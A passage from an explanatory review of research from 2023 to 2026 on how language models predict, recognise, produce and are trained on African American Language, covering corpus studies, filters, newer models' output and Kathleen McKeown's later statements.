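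GPT-4's gap was largest for the tweets and smallest for the hip-hop lyrics and focus groups. Deas and colleagues suggest that more AAL features lead to a larger gap. This fits the tweets, where such features seemed frequent, and the focus groups, where they were sparse. The lyrics fit less well, since they differ from their WME counterparts almost as much as the tweets do. Deas and colleagues attribute much of that difference to style, such as breaking grammatical rules to make a rhyme. Their explanation is possible, but they judged the frequency of AAL features by inspection and had only six sources to compare. Unusual spelling in the tweets could also explain their larger gap.

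### Predicting hidden words

The models were generally worse at predicting hidden words in AAL than in WME, and the difference was largest for verb phrases. GPT-3's perplexity for hidden verb phrases was 39% higher in AAL (12.2) than in WME (8.76). BART's was 29% higher for verb phrases, compared with 8% for noun phrases and 9% for random stretches of text.

Deas and colleagues suggest that verbs such as habitual *be* may be responsible. This is in some tension with their finding that models interpret habitual *be* correctly, although a model could interpret the form correctly and still fail to predict it. Another possible explanation is that WME verb phrases more often include an easily predicted "is" or "are". The published figures combine all verb phrases, so readers can't tell from them which feature caused the difficulty.

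GPT-3's result for random stretches is an exception to the general pattern. Its perplexity was 8.0 in AAL and 8.79 in WME, so the AAL was slightly easier for it to predict. The researchers ran GPT-3 only once, and the difference may be due to the words they happened to hide. GPT-3 was still by far the best of the three models at this task. BART's perplexities were above 2,000 in both varieties, so it was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among more than 2,000 equally likely words. Because BART did so poorly in both, the 9% gap between its two scores is weak evidence about whether it understands AAL.

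The entropy scores are even less informative. Deas and colleagues interpret them as showing that models are less confident in their predictions for AAL, but BART's average for random stretches was 5.56 in both varieties. The scale is also puzzling. They describe the measure as an average over the missing words, based on GPT-3's five most likely candidates for each one. Entropy over five candidates cannot exceed about 2.3 bits, yet GPT-3's published scores for WME are all above 13.

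According to the paper's abstract, there is evidence of bias in all six models. For T5 and BART, the only evidence is these prediction scores. The scores show that AAL was less familiar to the two models than WME, but not that the models misinterpreted it.

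## Training data, newer models and McKeown's later statements, 2024 to 2026

The 2023 study documented errors but did not show what caused them. McKeown had told Ng in 2020 that training data caused bias, and after 2023 her group began to look for evidence of this.

Deas, Grieser and colleagues first looked at spelling. *PhonATe* (2024) introduced a way to automatically add spellings that reflect AAL pronunciation, such as "dat" for "that", to existing texts. They measured how these spellings affected models that detect toxic language, judge sentiment and predict hidden words. Some spellings did much more harm than others, and further training on the altered texts reduced the measured bias. But tests that use artificial AAL may understate the problem. De Timmerman and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Fangru Lin and co-authors, in which adding AAL features by rule lowered models' scores on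 reasoning problems considerably less than having people rewrite the problems in AAL.

### How much AAL is in the training data?

The group then studied pretraining corpora, the large collections of text on which developers first train language models. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) examined 12 publicly available corpora. To find AAL, they used a statistical model that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor had built from tweets in 2016, and counted a document as AAL if the model gave AAL the highest probability of any category.

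By this count, AAL made up 0.007% of the documents in the RedPajama corpus and 0.07% of those in C4, a collection of web pages on which Google trained T5, one of the models in the 2023 study. The highest estimate was 0.18%, for a sample of the lightly filtered RedPajama-v2, though the published counts for that sample (684,099 of 176 million documents) would give 0.39%. Deas and colleagues call AAL underrepresented compared with US demographics. That comparison is loose, because people who speak AAL often write in WME and a document that only quotes some AAL may not count, but a better comparison would probably still show that 0.007% is low.

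Part of C4's shortage of AAL comes from a block list that removes any page containing a listed offensive term. The published counts imply that the list removed about 37% of the documents classed as AAL but only 8% of all documents.

The classifier is a serious weakness. Three native AAL speakers who had studied linguistics or computational linguistics judged 1,054 of the C4 texts it had selected.

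| Classifier's probability of AAL | Documents in C4 | Texts in which raters saw AAL features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 41,930 | 44.7% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 12,913 | 36.3% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 4,319 | 36.7% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 922 | 30.9% |
| 0.9 or more | 120 | 23.0% |

Most of the texts contained no AAL features, and the classifier was least accurate where it assigned the highest probabilities. Many of the texts it mislabeled were lists of search terms or of artists such as Lil Wayne. The table also covers only about 60,000 of the 280,604 C4 documents that the classifier counted as AAL, because it gave the others probabilities below 0.5. So the true share of AAL in C4 could be well below 0.07%, unless the classifier also missed a lot of AAL.

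### Whose AAL is it?

Deas and colleagues also asked whether the AAL in C4 was a good sample of how people speak. Raters thought 51% of the texts with AAL features in the filtered version of C4 were unlikely to be by a native speaker. They thought 70% of that 51% were not written by a person, which leaves about 15% of the texts with AAL features as apparently written by people who were not native speakers. These include exaggerated forum posts and companies' social media messages, one of which invites customers to "Ball out by clicking the link below". Some of these judgments may be wrong, since raters in the 2023 study thought 21% of the AAL written by people was unnatural or probably not human.

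Song lyrics are another source of distortion. About 12% of the AAL documents in the filtered C4 shared a run of eight tokens (words or pieces of words) with a hip-hop lyric. Some matches may be coincidences, since eight tokens can be an ordinary phrase, but the researchers think the true share is probably higher because no collection of lyrics is complete.

The figures on offensiveness are much weaker. The raters judged 28.9% of the texts inappropriate for a model to generate and 24.5% likely to reinforce stereotypes. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. Kappa was 0.75 for whether a text had AAL features, but 0.19 for appropriateness and −0.02 for stereotypes. Deas and colleagues had expected personal views to differ, and argue that developers should consult more AAL speakers. That is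 sensible, but three other raters might have flagged quite different texts as stereotyped.

### Do filters remove AAL?

Developers use quality filters to decide which texts stay in a corpus. Deas and colleagues ran 16 automatic filters, including some for language and toxicity, on equal numbers of AAL and WME texts from RedPajama-v2. Thirteen scored the AAL texts lower on average, which makes those filters more likely to remove them.

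This result depends on the same classifier. The researchers used only texts that it rated at least 0.8 likely to be AAL, and in C4 the raters had found AAL features in fewer than a third of such texts. Both corpora come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. If the classifier made similar errors in RedPajama-v2, many of the "AAL" texts were lists of names and search terms, which a good filter should remove.

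A second experiment used tweets, lyrics and CORAAL interviews instead. Eleven of the 16 filters were more likely to keep the interviews than the other two sources. The experiment had no matching WME texts, so it can't show whether the filters would be more likely to keep a WME interview. The researchers suggest that the choice of sources may matter more than the filters, because transcripts of everyday AAL are rare online, and the result supports this.

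Even a perfect count of the AAL in the training data would not prove that the data caused the errors found in 2023. To test that, someone would have to train two models that differ only in the AAL they learn from, then give both the same tests. Deas and colleagues trained no models, and they could not examine the data behind closed models such as GPT-4o.

Later stages of training may also contribute. In 2025 Joel Mire and co-authors, including Nicholas Deas but not McKeown, studied reward models, which score a language model's answers so that it can learn to produce better ones. According to De Timmerman and colleagues, these reward models disfavoured AAL and steered models toward WME, even when prompts were in AAL.

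### What newer models write

Other researchers tested newer models in 2026, mostly by looking at the language the models produce or prefer. In February, Dunlap and McCoy (2026), in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, compared three models with real speakers. They told each model to play an African American man or woman from a particular city being interviewed, and collected 1,000 interviews per model. They then counted seven grammatical features in these and in 272 CORAAL interviews. Four of the features appear below.

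| Uses per 10,000 sentences | People | Gemma 2 | Llama 3 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habitual *be* | 29.7 | 4.9 | 13.5 | 11.4 |
| *Done* for completed actions ("I done lost my wallet") | 11.4 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| *Ain't* | 85.2 | 253.9 | 159.4 | 0.7 |
| Multiple negation | 514.9 | 188.5 | 231.4 | 22.6 |

The models underused most features, but not all. Gemma 2 used *ain't* three times as often as people did. GPT-4o mini almost never used it but dropped the copula nearly twice as often as people did.

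The interview instructions never asked for AAL, so a model may have defaulted to WME for an African American interviewee. When Dunlap and McCoy asked the models to write tweets in AAL, Gemma 2 used habitual *be* 35.8 times per 10,000 sentences, fairly close to the 44.1 in real tweets, but Llama 3 used it only 4.3 times. The feature counts may also be unreliable, even though the programs that produced them were at least 96% accurate on a small hand-checked sample. Habitual *be* occurs in about 0.3% of the interview sentences, so a program that never detected it would still be about 99.7% accurate. The counts of *ain't* are more reliable because a program only has to find the word.

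Dunlap and McCoy also read ten interviews from each model. They found recurring stories of absent fathers, poverty, gangs, and escape through basketball or the military, along with some pride in Black history and language. They did not count how often real interviewees raise the same subjects. Still, the models repeatedly generated the same hard childhood after receiving only a gender and a city.

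### Why would a model "correct" AAL?

In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (July 2026), Wu, Emami and colleagues tested whether models predict that a text beginning in AAL will continue in AAL. They used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to translate 17,479 tweets from TwitterAAE into WME, then split each tweet and its translation into an opening and a continuation. They tested six open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download: Gemma 3, Mistral Small 3.1, Phi-3, Phi-4, Llama 3.1 70B and a smaller model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1.

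After an AAL opening, the WME continuation was easier for all six models to predict. When the researchers offered the two continuations as a multiple-choice question, most models chose WME more often. For example, after "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six chose "I'm going to stay in my room" over "Imma stay in my room". Across all the pairs, the model based on DeepSeek-R1 chose AAL close to 50% of the time, and Gemma 3 chose it 63.4% of the time. Gemma 3's result may not be stable, since it chose AAL 42.9% of the time on a separate set of 2,000 pairs.

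To find out which features had the most effect, Wu and colleagues calculated a score for each pair:

[log P(WME | WME) − log P(AAL | WME)] − [log P(AAL | AAL) − log P(WME | AAL)]

P(AAL | WME) is the probability that a model assigns to the AAL continuation after the WME opening, and the other terms follow the same pattern. The score is zero if a model favours the matching variety equally after both openings, and positive if it favours WME overall. Every model had its highest average score on texts with distinctive sentence constructions, especially multiple negation such as "ain't nobody".

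This result is compatible with the 2023 finding that models could interpret double negation, because the two studies measured different things. The 2023 study had models convey the meaning of an AAL sentence in WME, while Wu and colleagues measured which variety a model predicted would come next. A model can interpret "ain't nobody" correctly and still predict that WME will follow it.

Another possible explanation for the preference is that models can more easily predict tidy prose written by another model. A language model wrote the WME continuations, while the AAL ones came from real tweets with odd spellings and abbreviations. Gemini had also translated each WME text back into AAL, which would have allowed a partial check, but the researchers used those back-translations for a sentiment test instead. In that test, they kept only posts for which a model gave the original and the back-translation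 the same label. Gemma 3 still labeled the WME version differently for 13% of these posts, and Llama 3.1 did so for 48%, so translation errors are unlikely to explain most of the inconsistency.

Wu and colleagues also tried to reduce the preference without retraining the models. They averaged the difference between a model's internal activity on AAL openings and on their WME equivalents, then added some of that average difference to its activity as it ran. The altered models chose AAL after an AAL opening 50% to 66% of the time, an increase of 18 to 24 percentage points. Three native speakers on the research team compared continuations of 200 AAL openings without knowing which came from the altered models. They judged the altered model's continuation the better match 73.0% of the time and the original's 9.8% of the time. The altered models' continuations also seemed exaggerated less often,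 at 5.1% compared with 35.2%. The models had evidently already learned more about AAL than their usual output showed.

### Recognizing AAL without using it

In November, De Timmerman and colleagues tested recognition and production on the same material. De Timmerman is also at Columbia, but McKeown was not an author. The researchers took 100 five-turn excerpts from CORAAL interviews in which the interviewer was African American and knew the speaker well. They tested GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, running Gemini both with and without a reasoning step before its answer.

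Gemini with reasoning was the best at detecting five AAL features, with an F1 score of 0.91. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses features or reports ones that aren't there. All three set-ups recognized multiple negation in every excerpt that contained it, at least with the standard prompt, but Gemini without reasoning also reported it in many excerpts that didn't contain it.

The models then wrote the next turn of each conversation excerpt 50 times. They received a one-line summary of what the speaker had said but no instruction about dialect. Gemini with reasoning, which had been best at recognizing AAL, used at least one of the five features in only 5.0% of its turns. The rate was 7.1% for Gemini without reasoning, 7.5% for GPT-4.1 mini and 14% for the human speakers.

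The human figure comes from 100 turns, so with sampling error alone, the true rate could be about 8% to 22%. The summaries were in WME, which may have made the models more likely to use it. The gap is probably real, but "half as often as people" is a rough estimate. No AAL speaker took part in the evaluation, so the study can't show how AAL speakers would react to the turns.

Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, studied models' attitudes rather than their comprehension. They took 260 tweet pairs from Groenwold and colleagues (2020) and presented each version as the words of a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate. All ten open-weight models associated AAL with more negative adjectives than WME. A model could understand an AAL message fully and still make these associations, so better comprehension would not necessarily remove the risk of unfair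 treatment. However, the researchers measured word probabilities and did not test housing decisions.

None of these four studies tested the leading models of late 2026, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. De Timmerman and colleagues acknowledge that even their closed models were the smaller versions available. None of the four repeated the 2023 rewriting task with human ratings of meaning, so they don't show whether newer models still misread sentences like "It used to be broken controllers".

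### Should models write AAL at all?

Much of this work treats a lack of AAL in a model's output as a fault. The 2023 paper focused more on whether models could interpret AAL. There is some evidence that AAL speakers don't want chatbots to use it. Deas and colleagues cite *Finding A Voice* (Finch, Paek and colleagues, 2025) as showing that African American users prefer chatbots that reply in WME. De Timmerman and colleagues describe the same study slightly more narrowly, saying that AAL speakers rated text chatbots lower the more AAL features the replies contained.

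Sandra Sandoval and co-authors also studied Black Americans' preferences in 2025. Their participants tended to prefer mainstream English as the default in formal settings and were more interested in AAL in informal ones. Quality doesn't seem to be the only obstacle to models using AAL, since participants found the models' AAL about as authentic as transcripts of Black Americans' speech when the models were given suitable prompts and examples. Dunlap and McCoy gave their models no examples, which may help explain why their results were so much worse.

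De Timmerman and colleagues would like models to adapt to AAL speakers without being asked, because having to ask burdens people whom the technology already serves badly. They also cite earlier evidence that telling a model to match a user's language variety makes its replies more stereotyped. Their objection to the burden is fair, but automatic adaptation has a drawback too if many users dislike the result. Users could easily feel mocked by a chatbot that guesses their dialect and imitates it.

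The case for writing AAL is stronger when a model edits or continues a user's own text. Wu and colleagues argue that switching to WME in those cases replaces the user's voice. Finch and colleagues' finding is about the chatbot's voice, so a user could reasonably want a chatbot to answer in WME but leave their AAL alone when it corrects a typo. The model needs to understand AAL to do either.

Deas and colleagues, with McKeown as last author, take a similar position in *Data Caricatures*. They want models to understand AAL but say that models need not generate it and should not caricature it. They also warn that collecting more AAL without its speakers' consent could threaten their privacy, which adds to the group's earlier concern about surveillance.

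### McKeown in her own name

McKeown accepted her Lifetime Achievement Award in Vienna on 30 July 2025 with a speech about her career. The following July she published what she calls a "rough transcript" of it, *Retrospective and Future Views* (McKeown, 2026). In the abstract she lists the speech's four subjects as language generation, summarization, social media analysis and the analysis of artwork, and does not mention AAL or fairness. She also says that she played videos of her current students talking about their research and where they think the field is heading, and she dedicates the paper to her students.

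In the university's account of the award, Young places the AAL research under social media analysis. She writes that McKeown's work has investigated how well language models understand AAL and "how they need to change to do so", but she does not quote McKeown on the subject. McKeown's own recorded statements about AAL are general ones she made elsewhere, such as her remark that most language-processing models learn from Standard American English. The findings about particular models and corpora come from papers she wrote with Deas and others.

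Columbia University reports that McKeown called for universities to balance industry's focus on large language models by doing more research on small models and on making models easier to control and interpret, and more ethical research with social impact. The university's summary does not connect this appeal to AAL.
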